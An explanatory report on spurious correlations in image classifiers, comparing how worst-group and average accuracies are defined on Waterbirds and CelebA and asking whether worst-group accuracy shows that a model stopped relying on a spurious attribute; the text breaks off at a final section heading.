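# Worst-group accuracy as evidence that a spurious correlation was removed

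## What are spurious correlations, and what would removing one mean?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between the label a classifier has to predict and some property of the input that accompanies the label in the training data but doesn't define it. Photographs of ducks usually show water, so a classifier trained on them can score well by recognising the water, and then fail on a duck in a field. The same failure occurs where mistakes are more serious. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the scans instead of signs of the disease.

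Researchers have proposed many corrections, which are changes to a model's data, training, weights or activations meant to stop it from using such a property. They usually judge a correction by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group when the test examples are grouped by label and misleading property. Worst-group accuracy may rise because the model has stopped using the property, but it can also rise for other reasons. The terms needed to distinguish these causes are easiest to explain with two image datasets that recur in this literature.

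### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and placing them on new backgrounds. The photographs came from an existing collection that supplies each bird's species and outline. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because the rare combinations would otherwise have too few images to measure accuracy on them.

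In this example, the background is the *spurious attribute*, a property of the input that correlates with the label in training but does not define it. The bird is the *core feature*, the part of the input that defines the label. A *group* is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are *minority groups*, which are rare in training because they do not fit the correlation.

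CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with annotated traits, and it contains a naturally occurring spurious correlation. The task is to decide whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female.

| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
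| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |

Several papers attach the Waterbirds counts to the wrong groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water and the 56 as landbirds on water, which swaps the names of both the birds and the backgrounds. (Their CelebA counts are correct.) Kirichenko and colleagues make the same swap, and it appears as recently as 2025 in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning*. Readers can't detect the error from the percentages, since 95% of each kind of bird is on its matching background under either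 naming. But Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give a total of 4,795 training images, which matches the sum of the four counts, and identify the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land. The table in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) has the names right. So do LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, who also note that some of the bird labels in Waterbirds are wrong and that researchers customarily leave them uncorrected. With the correct names, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 3.3 to 1, and a reader who relies on the swapped table will look for the weakest results in the wrong group.

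The two correlations differ in kind. A model that looked only at the background would label 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. Gender gives no such shortcut in CelebA: 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody, which is right 85.1% of the time and would be the best guess without knowing the gender too. Gender can only tip the cases in which the hair leaves some doubt. (Both datasets also contain far more examples of one label than of the other, a separate imbalance with effects of its own.)

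CelebA also shows how loosely the field uses the word "spurious". In statistics, it describes a non-causal relationship that arises from coincidence or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that machine-learning researchers instead judge whether a correlation is spurious by how it affects the model's behaviour, whether it helps or hinders the task, and whether it fits wider norms. The count of blond women in CelebA is correct, but the correlation between hair colour and gender is spurious because the task is to judge hair. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate communities study the same failure under names such as shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, and rarely cite one another.

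### Why ordinary training learns the shortcut

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. Groups do not appear in the formula, so each one counts in proportion to its size. The 240 minority images in Waterbirds make up 5% of the average, and the waterbirds on land 1.2%. A model can do badly on all of them at little cost.

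On data that resemble the training set, the shortcut also carries real information. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe an input $x$ as a core feature $x_{core}$ together with an attribute $a$, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{core}\mid y)}{P(x_{core})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{core})}{P(a\mid x_{core})}\cdot P(y).$$

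The middle factor is the attribute's contribution. It exceeds 1, and so pushes the prediction towards the label, when the attribute is more frequent with this label than we would expect from the core feature alone. If the bird determined the label with certainty, the factor for the correct label would be exactly 1 and the background would add nothing. The background therefore helps when the bird is hard to make out. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where a model that makes some use of the spurious feature can have a lower test loss as long as the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

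That would explain a modest use of the background in doubtful cases. ERM relies on spurious features more than that, as a toy problem from Idrissi and colleagues shows. Each input has one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and 1,200 coordinates of pure noise. A classifier using only the core coordinate would err about once in a hundred billion cases. The spurious coordinate has a correlation of only 0.8 with the label, but it is scaled to be four times as large, so the classifier learns it much faster. The ERM classifier separated the majority examples by the spurious coordinate and then used the noise to memorize the exceptions one by one. When they discarded majority examples until all groups were equal in size, the classifier used the core coordinate instead.

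Memorizing a few exceptions can be easier for a model than learning the harder feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) centred their theory on this idea in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, arguing that training favours solutions that memorize fewer examples, and that a model using the shortcut has to memorize only the minority. They concluded that enlarging a model can hurt the minority groups even while average accuracy improves. LaBonte and colleagues later qualified this, finding that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, provided that the training also balanced the classes suitably.

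Early results on real images are consistent with this account. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds. The model classified every training image correctly, including those in minority groups, and reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set, but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the corresponding test figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. ERM's results also depend on how the model is tuned and selected. Two years later Idrissi and colleagues used the same type of network, searched more widely for training settings, and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their ERM models averaged 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 79.7% on that of CelebA, with no correction beyond the choice of model.

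### The standard corrections

*Balancing* changes how often the model trains on each kind of example, by discarding examples from the larger sets or drawing more often from the smaller ones. Class balancing equalizes the number of examples per label, while group balancing equalizes the number per group and therefore needs *group labels*, which record each example's group. Discarding can remove most of the data, as in Waterbirds, where cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of 4,795 images.

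Earlier researchers had proposed group distributionally robust optimization, or *Group DRO*, for shifts in labels and in data sources. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to spurious correlations in large neural networks and developed a new training algorithm for it. Group DRO minimizes the average loss of the group with the highest loss, instead of the average loss over all examples. To do this, the algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it while that group's loss is high. The method needs group labels for the whole training set. It worked well only when strong regularization or early stopping kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

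*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids group labels in training. It briefly trains an ERM model, then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats the examples the first one misclassified many times. The method assumes that most of these examples contradict the correlation. It still needs a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings.

*Last-layer retraining*, which Kirichenko and colleagues call Deep Feature Reweighting, replaces only the final linear layer of a network already trained with ERM. This layer sets how much each internal feature counts towards each class. The new layer is a logistic regression fitted to a small group-balanced dataset, ideally of images the network has not trained on.

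### Three meanings of "removed"

A claim that one of these methods removed a spurious correlation can be about the training data, what the network encodes, or what its output depends on.

Group balancing removes the correlation from the data by construction. When every group has 56 images, the background carries no information about the type of bird. Class balancing does not do this, since the numbers of landbirds and waterbirds can be equal while 95% of each remain on the matching background. A model trained on data without the correlation may still be affected by backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds against plain grey, so the background could not correlate with the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on test images with grey backgrounds and 75.2% on the usual test images with scenery. The scenery evidently affected the output, but it was also new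 to the network, so the drop does not prove that the network used water to identify waterbirds.

The claim about encoding is that the attribute can no longer be recovered from the network's internal activations. Some corrections aim at this directly. P-ClArC, which Delzer and Bender tested, finds the direction in the activations associated with the attribute and projects it out. But a network can encode something without using it. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this for the core feature, using images that stack an easy picture on top of a harder one. When the easy picture matched the label in all training examples, the network scored 0% on the worst group, so it was relying on the easy picture alone. Yet in two of the three versions of the task, a logistic regression on the network's features could recover the harder picture well. Similarly, a network can still encode a background after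 a correction stops it from using that background. Last-layer retraining leaves all earlier layers unchanged, so they still encode whatever they did before about the background.

The third claim is about *reliance*, which is how much the model's output depends on the spurious attribute when everything else in the input stays fixed. This report uses "removed" in this sense because it concerns what the classifier does with an image. If the model is written as a function $f(c,a)$ of the attribute $a$ and everything else $c$, reliance is gone when $f(c,a)=f(c,a')$ for every $c$ and every pair of attribute values. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), discusses the same idea under the name counterfactual invariance. For Waterbirds, the test is to paste the same bird on a forest and then on a lake, and compare the outputs. The *flip rate* is the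 share of inputs whose predicted class changes. It can be zero while some reliance remains, since the scores may shift without changing the predicted class.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds, the scores their network gave the two classes were close to a sum of one term for the bird and one for the background. To end the network's reliance on the background, a correction has to make the background term the same for land and water. If only the bird term grew, the network would also classify more waterbirds on land correctly, but it would rely on the background as much as before.

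## How are worst-group and average-group accuracy calculated?

Worst-group accuracy and the averages that papers print beside it all summarize the same few numbers, the accuracies within each group. Let $n_g$ be the number of test examples in group $g$, $y_i$ the correct label of example $i$, and $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction. The group accuracy is the share of the group that the model classifies correctly:

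$$A_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,\in\,g}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i=y_i\}.$$

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, define worst-group accuracy as the minimum of these values and average-group accuracy as their plain mean. With $G$ groups,

$$A_{\text{worst}}=\min_{g}A_g,\qquad A_{\text{group}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}A_g.$$

Two other averages take the size of the groups into account. Raw test accuracy is the share of all $n$ test examples that the model gets right, so each group counts in proportion to its size in the test set. Adjusted average accuracy uses the group's size in the training set instead, where $m_g$ of the $m$ training examples belong to group $g$:

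$$A_{\text{raw}}=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}A_g,\qquad A_{\text{adj}}=\sum_{g}\frac{m_g}{m}A_g.$$

Many papers also report a gap, which is an average accuracy minus $A_{\text{worst}}$.

### A Waterbirds example

Suppose that a model has the following accuracies on the four groups of Waterbirds.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99% |
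| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 70% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 95% |

The test counts come from *ExMap* (2024) and add up to 5,794, the total that Yang and colleagues give. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) lists 2,225 landbirds on water, which is almost certainly a misprint. The test set splits landbirds evenly between the two backgrounds, and using 2,225 would leave the total 30 images short.

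The worst-group accuracy is 70%, and the average-group accuracy is (99 + 80 + 70 + 95)/4 = 86.0%. The two size-weighted averages are

$$A_{\text{raw}}=\frac{2255(0.99+0.80)+642(0.70+0.95)}{5794}\approx 87.9\%,$$

$$A_{\text{adj}}=\frac{3498(0.99)+184(0.80)+56(0.70)+1057(0.95)}{4795}\approx 97.05\%.$$

One model can therefore have an accuracy of 70%, 86%, 88% or 97%, depending on the formula. The formulas also differ in how much they respond to a change in one group's accuracy. If accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 70% to 80%, worst-group accuracy would rise by 10 points, average-group accuracy by 2.5, raw accuracy by 1.1 and the adjusted average by only 0.12. The adjusted average can therefore stay high while the model misclassifies almost all of the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, the adjusted average was 93.8%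 and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

### Three meanings of "average accuracy"

Sagawa and colleagues used the adjusted average because the Waterbirds test set has different group proportions from the training set. Weighting by the training proportions estimates how the model would do on data with the same group proportions as its training set. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) does the same for Waterbirds, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also weights its average accuracy by training-group sizes. Seo and Han report the adjusted average for Waterbirds but raw accuracy for CelebA. The two averages differ little on CelebA because its training and test sets have similar group proportions. Blond men, for example, make up 0.9% of both.

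How the average is calculated matters a great deal on Waterbirds. *SegDebias* (2025), which tests corrections for models that link images with text, defines average accuracy as the mean over all examples for both Waterbirds and CelebA. Taken literally, this is raw test accuracy. The model in the example would then have an average of 87.9% in one paper and 97.05% in another, and a reader who compared the two tables might conclude that one correction had lowered accuracy by nine points.

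Other papers mean the average-group accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives each of four groups a weight of one quarter and calls the result mean accuracy, while Seo and Han call it unbiased accuracy. Yang and colleagues use "adjusted accuracy" for accuracy on a group-balanced dataset, which is also the average-group accuracy. So "adjusted" can refer to either the 86.0% or the 97.05% in the example, depending on how the paper defines it.

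The gap between average and worst-group accuracy depends on which average is used. It is 27.05 points with the adjusted average, 17.9 with raw accuracy and 16.0 with average-group accuracy. The gap can also shrink partly because the average falls. In one experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, a change to Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the adjusted average from 96.6% to 93.7%. The gap shrank by 8.8 points, and about a third of that came from the lower average.

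Worst-group accuracy is sometimes an average of several minima. When a dataset has several sensitive attributes, the paper on tabular models takes the lowest group accuracy for each attribute and averages them. If the minimum were 60% for one attribute and 90% for another, the worst-group accuracy would be 75%, even though one group's accuracy would be 60%.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. A group's accuracy is a weighted mean of the accuracies of its parts, so splitting a group can lower the minimum but never raise it. Splitting makes a large difference in *ExMap*'s results on UrbanCars, a dataset of urban and country cars in which both the background and a second object in the picture are correlated with the type of car. When the researchers formed four groups from the label and the background alone, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 55.6%.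 On cars whose background and second object were both uncommon for their type, ERM's accuracy was 69 points below its mean, so it was at most 31%.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) discusses datasets with many classes and image styles, where the number of groups grows with the square of the number of classes. With more groups, it is more likely that one is unusually hard or that a small one scores badly by chance, so worst-group accuracies from datasets with 4 and 64 groups are not directly comparable. The paper suggests also looking at several of the lowest-scoring groups. With eight classes, choosing models by their three worst groups almost always led to better fairness results.

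### Worst-group accuracy as a guarantee

All of these scores for the four Waterbirds groups are weighted means of group accuracies. The weights can be the training shares, the test shares or equal shares, and worst-group accuracy puts the entire weight on the lowest group. This way of looking at it explains why Sagawa and colleagues designed Group DRO as they did. They assumed that a model will meet the same groups in use as in training, but in unknown proportions $q_1,\dots,q_G$ that add up to 1. If $L_g$ is the expected loss on group $g$, the expected loss on such a mixture is $\sum_g q_gL_g$, and its highest possible value is

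$$\max_{q}\sum_{g}q_gL_g=\max_{g}L_g.$$

The loss on a mixture is a weighted mean of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest group loss, and it equals that loss when the mixture consists of that group alone. Minimizing the highest group loss, as Group DRO does, is therefore enough to protect a model against every possible mixture. Likewise, if we take the measured accuracies as exact, the model in the example has an expected accuracy of at least 70% on any mixture of the four groups.

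The method belongs to a wider family called distributionally robust optimization, which often guards against every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this because it can produce overly pessimistic models, optimized for implausible cases. They used groups instead, which limit the distributions to changes that someone has a reason to expect, such as more waterbirds on land.

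Minimizing a loss that gives each group a fixed weight, such as an equal one, can't always replace Group DRO. For convex losses (roughly, those with a single valley), Sagawa and colleagues proved that under mild conditions some set of weights makes the Group DRO solution optimal for the weighted loss too. But the right weights depend on that solution, so they aren't known in advance. For other losses, including those of neural networks, suitable weights may not exist. In the paper's toy problem with two data points, the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

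The guarantee covers changes in the proportions of the groups but does not cover changes within them. The paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets changed the mix of bird species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing methods it tested. Group DRO also minimizes a loss that penalizes low-confidence answers even when they are correct, so the group with the highest loss may not have the lowest accuracy.

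### Where false alarms appear

Accuracy on waterbirds on land is the share of those waterbirds that the model classifies correctly. This is the *recall* for waterbirds among images with a land background, and Yang and colleagues describe worst-group accuracy as a worst-case recall conditioned on the attribute. *SegDebias* calls it a precision, but precision is the share of the model's "waterbird" predictions that are correct.

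When the model mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, its precision for waterbirds falls, but its accuracy on the two waterbird groups does not change, because the image belongs to a landbird group. In the example, the model makes this mistake on 1% of the landbirds on land (about 23 test images) and 20% of the landbirds on water (451 images). It correctly identifies about 1,059 waterbirds, so only 69.1% of its "waterbird" predictions are correct. This precision cannot be calculated from any single group's accuracy.

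The errors in the worst group are sometimes false positives. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports results for a classifier that labels internet comments from the CivilComments dataset as toxic or non-toxic. The classifier's lowest group accuracy was 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. It wrongly flagged the other 56% of these comments as toxic.

Yang and colleagues benchmarked many models. In the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher average-group accuracy but lower worst precision, which in a two-class task is the lower of the two classes' precisions. One possible reason is that the classes differ in size. If the error rate on a large class rises slightly, the model mislabels many more examples as the small class, and these can outnumber the additional small-class examples it now recognizes.

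### When the worst group changes

The training data determine which groups are minorities, but the worst group depends on the model, and a correction can change which group it is. In a model without any correction, the worst group is often a minority group, and papers often describe it as one. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) says that worst-group accuracy measures performance on "the most vulnerable minority group". Ye and colleagues write, more cautiously, that the worst groups are usually the minority ones.

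Suppose that a correction makes the example model readier to answer "waterbird" on either background:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 78% |
| Waterbirds on land | 70% | 85% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 97% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 70% | 78% |
| Average-group accuracy | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Raw test accuracy | 87.9% | 85.6% |
| Adjusted average accuracy | 97.05% | 91.0% |
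| Precision for waterbirds | 69.1% | 61.8% |

Accuracy on waterbirds on land rises by 15 points, but worst-group accuracy rises by only 8, because landbirds on water are now the worst group. The 8 points are not an improvement in any group. They are the difference between the old accuracy of one group and the new accuracy of another, and the new worst group has itself become slightly worse. If a group is the worst before a correction, the rise in worst-group accuracy can never be larger than the rise in that group's own accuracy, though it can be much smaller. (Accuracy on bias-conflicting examples is different again, since it pools both minority groups.)

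Small groups tend to do worse on new data than in training, so Sagawa and colleagues added a term $C/\sqrt{m_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $m_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. This made Group DRO give more weight to small groups. On Waterbirds, the term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With $C=0$, waterbirds on land had the lowest validation accuracy. With $C=2$, accuracy was roughly balanced across groups. With $C=4$, the small groups improved, but large ones such as landbirds on land got worse.

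Seo and Han's results also show that a majority group can end up less accurate than the average of the groups after a standard correction. On Waterbirds, their ERM models had a worst-group accuracy of 76.3%, an average-group accuracy of 89.4% and an adjusted average of 97.2%. When they discarded training images until all groups were the same size, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.5%, while average-group accuracy fell to 88.2% and the adjusted average fell to 87.3%. The two majority groups carry 95% of the weight in the adjusted average, so at least one of them must have been less accurate than the mean of the four groups for the adjusted average to be lower than the average-group accuracy.

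Giving a rare group extra weight may not raise worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also tested MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "never". Sampling all six groups equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for Group DRO. They suspected that equal sampling had put too much emphasis on the rare group and too little on the others. The difference from ERM is no larger than the standard deviation of either figure, so it is weak evidence of harm, but equal sampling clearly did not improve worst-group accuracy as Group DRO did.

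The worst group can also change between training runs, in which case averaging the worst-group accuracy over runs gives a lower number than averaging each group's accuracy first and then taking the minimum. For example, if two groups score 80% and 90% in one run and 90% and 80% in the next, the worst-group accuracy is 80% in both runs, so its mean is 80%. Each group's mean accuracy is 85%, so the minimum of those means is 85%.

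## What do group accuracies say about reliance on the spurious attribute?

Researchers routinely treat high worst-group accuracy as a sign that a model does not rely on the spurious attribute. In *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, Li, Liu and Hu (2023) write that a high score "would indicate that the model is not exploiting the spurious attributes". In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) call worst-group accuracy the standard metric for evaluating whether models use spurious correlations. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) presents a method that beat standard training by 12% on the worst group of Waterbirds, and concludes that the resulting models rely less on the background.

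Spelled out for Waterbirds, the argument is:

1. A model that uses the background fails where the background misleads.
2. This model no longer fails there.
3. Therefore, this model no longer uses the background.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the first is true only when reliance is heavy, and the second is usually only partly true.

### Does a model that uses the background have to fail?

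Ye and colleagues describe a model that predicts the label only from the spurious attribute, such as the background, and is wrong whenever the attribute appears with a label other than its usual one. Some real networks come close to this. Delzer and Bender found that when the spurious attribute was very simple, such as the brightness of a background or the opacity of a watermark, their models relied on it almost exclusively, and accuracy on the minority groups dropped steeply.

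Many networks use both the bird and the background. Suppose a model's score for "waterbird" is $b+h$ on water and $b-h$ on land, where $b$ is the evidence from the bird and $h$ is the contribution of the background. The model predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. Let $h=1$. A gull with $b=3$ scores 4 on water and 2 on land, so the model classifies it correctly on both. A duck with $b=0.5$ scores 1.5 on water and −0.5 on land, so the model misclassifies it on land. The background causes errors only on birds whose own evidence is weaker than $h$.

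If further training tripled $b$ for every bird, the duck would score 0.5 on land and the model would classify it correctly, although $h$, and so the model's reliance on the background, would be the same as before. (Lowering the threshold for answering "waterbird" could also rescue the duck without changing $h$.)

Le and colleagues warn that a model influenced by a spurious correlation will not necessarily misclassify examples that lack it. They make this point against correction methods that look for minority examples among an ERM model's mistakes, but it applies equally to worst-group accuracy.

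The claim that a corrected model "no longer fails" often means that its accuracy on the worst group rose from, say, 60% to 90%. The background could still cause all of the remaining errors.

### What follows if a model ignores the background?

The opposite inference, from the absence of reliance to the accuracies we should then see, is easier to defend. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a predictor that doesn't rely on the spurious attribute counterfactually invariant. They proved that when the label causes the features of the input, as a film reviewer's opinion causes the words of the review, such a predictor's output is statistically independent of the attribute among examples with the same label. Fairness researchers call this condition equalized odds. For Waterbirds, it means that a model without reliance should be equally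 accurate on waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, apart from chance.

The theorem guarantees equal accuracies, but they can be low, so a low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a classifier relies on the spurious attribute. A classifier that labels every image "landbird" ignores the background, yet its worst-group accuracy is 0%. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals* interprets a worst-group accuracy of 0 on Waterbirds as revealing a strong spurious correlation with the land background, but this classifier would get the same score.

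Equal accuracies don't prove that reliance is absent, either. Veitch and colleagues call their condition necessary but not sufficient, for two reasons. First, equalized odds describes whole groups, while invariance has to hold for each input. For example, a dark bird might be hard to make out against a forest, and a pale one against bright water. If the two problems were equally common, the group accuracies would match, even though the background determined whether the model recognized each of these birds. Second, the causal model may omit a variable that affects both the attribute and the input, or the data may lack some values of the attribute. For example, tests on land and water backgrounds can't show how a model would respond to snow.

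### Bounds on the flip rate

Group accuracies do limit how often the predicted class can depend on the background. The following derivation is this report's own.

Take all the waterbirds and imagine each one on land and on water. Assume that changing only the background turns examples of one group into typical examples of the other, so that the error rates on these images are the error rates of the two groups. Call them $e_L$ on land and $e_W$ on water, and let $p$ be the share of birds that the model gets wrong on both backgrounds. Then it gets a share $e_L-p$ wrong only on land and a share $e_W-p$ wrong only on water. In a two-class task, these are exactly the birds whose predicted class changes with the background, so the flip rate is

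$$F=(e_L-p)+(e_W-p)=e_L+e_W-2p.$$

The group accuracies do not reveal $p$, but it cannot be negative or larger than the smaller of the two error rates. Therefore

$$|e_L-e_W|\;\le\;F\;\le\;e_L+e_W.$$

The flip rate within a label is at least the difference between the two groups' error rates and at most their sum. (With more than two classes, a bird can also flip from one wrong answer to another. This adds at most $p$ to the flip rate, so the same limits hold.)

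| Accuracies of the two groups | Error rates | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 80% | 5% and 20% | 15% | 25% |
| 85% and 85% | 15% and 15% | 0% | 30% |

If a model classifies the same 100 birds on two backgrounds, with 95% accuracy on one and 80% on the other, changing the background must change its answer for at least 15 birds. If its accuracy is 85% on both, it makes 15 errors on each background. No predictions flip if it gets the same 15 birds wrong both times, but 30 flip if it gets a different 15 birds wrong on each.

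If a correction took a model from the first row of the table to the second, worst-group accuracy would rise from 80% to 85% and the gap between the groups would disappear. The flip rate might still double, from 15% to 30%.

If we know only the worst-group accuracy $w$, we know that no group has an error rate above $1-w$. The sum of two error rates is then at most $2(1-w)$, which gives

$$F\le 2(1-w).$$

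This limit is loose at the scores that papers usually report. Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0% for ERM on Waterbirds, which allows a flip rate of up to 80%. Their best Group DRO figure in the previous section, 90.5%, still allows up to 19%. Worst-group accuracy would have to reach 97.5% to guarantee a flip rate of at most 5%. There is no corresponding lower limit, because a model with any worst-group accuracy could misclassify exactly the same birds on both backgrounds.

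A large enough improvement can prove that the flip rate fell, if we know both group accuracies for the label. If a model starts with accuracies of 95% and 60%, its flip rate is at least 35%. If any correction method brings both accuracies to 90%, the flip rate is then at most 20%, a drop of at least 15 percentage points.

If the background shifts every bird's score in the same direction, as in the model with $b$ and $h$, the model misclassifies a waterbird on land whenever it misclassifies that bird on water. Then $p=e_W$, and the flip rate is exactly $e_L-e_W$. Under this assumption, the accuracy gap between two groups with the same label equals the flip rate, while worst-group accuracy still gives only an upper bound on it.

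All of this depends on the altered examples being typical of the other group. Waterbirds comes close to meeting this condition because its images are birds pasted onto backgrounds. CelebA is less suitable because changing only the gender in a portrait of a blond woman might not produce a typical picture of a blond man. The two groups can also differ in hair length, styling or shade. If the blond men had darker hair on average, a model that used only hair would be less accurate on them, creating an accuracy gap without any reliance on gender.

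### Evidence that the metric follows reliance

Given these limits, worst-group accuracy need not track reliance on the spurious attribute, but the two may still move together in practice. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) tested something close to this by estimating the mutual information between a network's representation $Z$ (the output of its last hidden layer) and the label, $I(Y;Z)$, and between $Z$ and the spurious attribute, $I(A;Z)$. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

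The first experiments used coloured images of handwritten digits, sorted into five classes with one colour assigned to each. Across a series of training sets, the share of images with their class's colour increased, while the test images had random colours. As this correlation strengthened, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell, the information about colour rose and the information about the digit fell. Just Train Twice kept much more information about the digit than about the colour, and its worst-group accuracy fell less. When 99.5% of training images had the matching colour, its worst-group accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 0% for ERM.

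The researchers then studied Waterbirds and CelebA. Their correction method, Correct-N-Contrast, uses an ERM model's predictions as a guess at the spurious attribute. It trains a second network to give similar representations to images of the same class that received different ERM predictions, and dissimilar representations to images of different classes that received the same prediction. To see which parts of the method mattered, they also trained versions with looser rules for choosing the images. The table gives the information estimates in tenths.

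| Dataset | Rule for choosing images | Worst-group accuracy | $I(Y;Z)$ | $I(A;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Class only, for similar and dissimilar images | 62.3% | 3.59 | 4.84 |
| Waterbirds | Dissimilar images need only a different class | 82.2% | 3.59 | 1.60 |
| Waterbirds | Dissimilar images need only the same ERM prediction | 86.1% | 3.50 | 0.16 |
| Waterbirds | Full method | 88.5% | 3.56 | 0.02 |
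| CelebA | Class only, for similar and dissimilar images | 61.5% | 2.29 | 3.22 |
| CelebA | Dissimilar images need only the same ERM prediction | 75.0% | 2.08 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | Dissimilar images need only a different class | 79.2% | 2.34 | 2.38 |
| CelebA | Full method | 88.8% | 2.44 | 1.45 |

The Waterbirds results are good evidence for the metric. Across the four versions, worst-group accuracy rises by 26 points as information about the background almost vanishes, while information about the bird hardly changes. Better encoding of the bird therefore seems unlikely to explain the rise. On CelebA, the two middle versions don't fit this pattern, since the one with less information about gender also has lower worst-group accuracy. But the CelebA results varied between runs by more than the difference between these two versions, so this exception is weak evidence against the metric.

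Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a link. They define an alignment loss, which is the average distance between the representations of examples that share a label but differ in the attribute. They proved that, for each class, the gap between the worst group's loss and the class average is at most a constant times the alignment loss, plus a term for sampling error. A small alignment loss therefore ensures a small gap, but the converse does not follow. On Waterbirds, the version with 86.1% worst-group accuracy even had a higher alignment loss than the version with 82.2%.

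However, these measurements concern what the network encodes, not what it uses. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) also draws this distinction for demographic attributes. In CelebA, hair colour is correlated with gender, so even a network that encoded only hair colour would have an $I(A;Z)$ above zero on images with the dataset's usual proportions.

### Correlations across models

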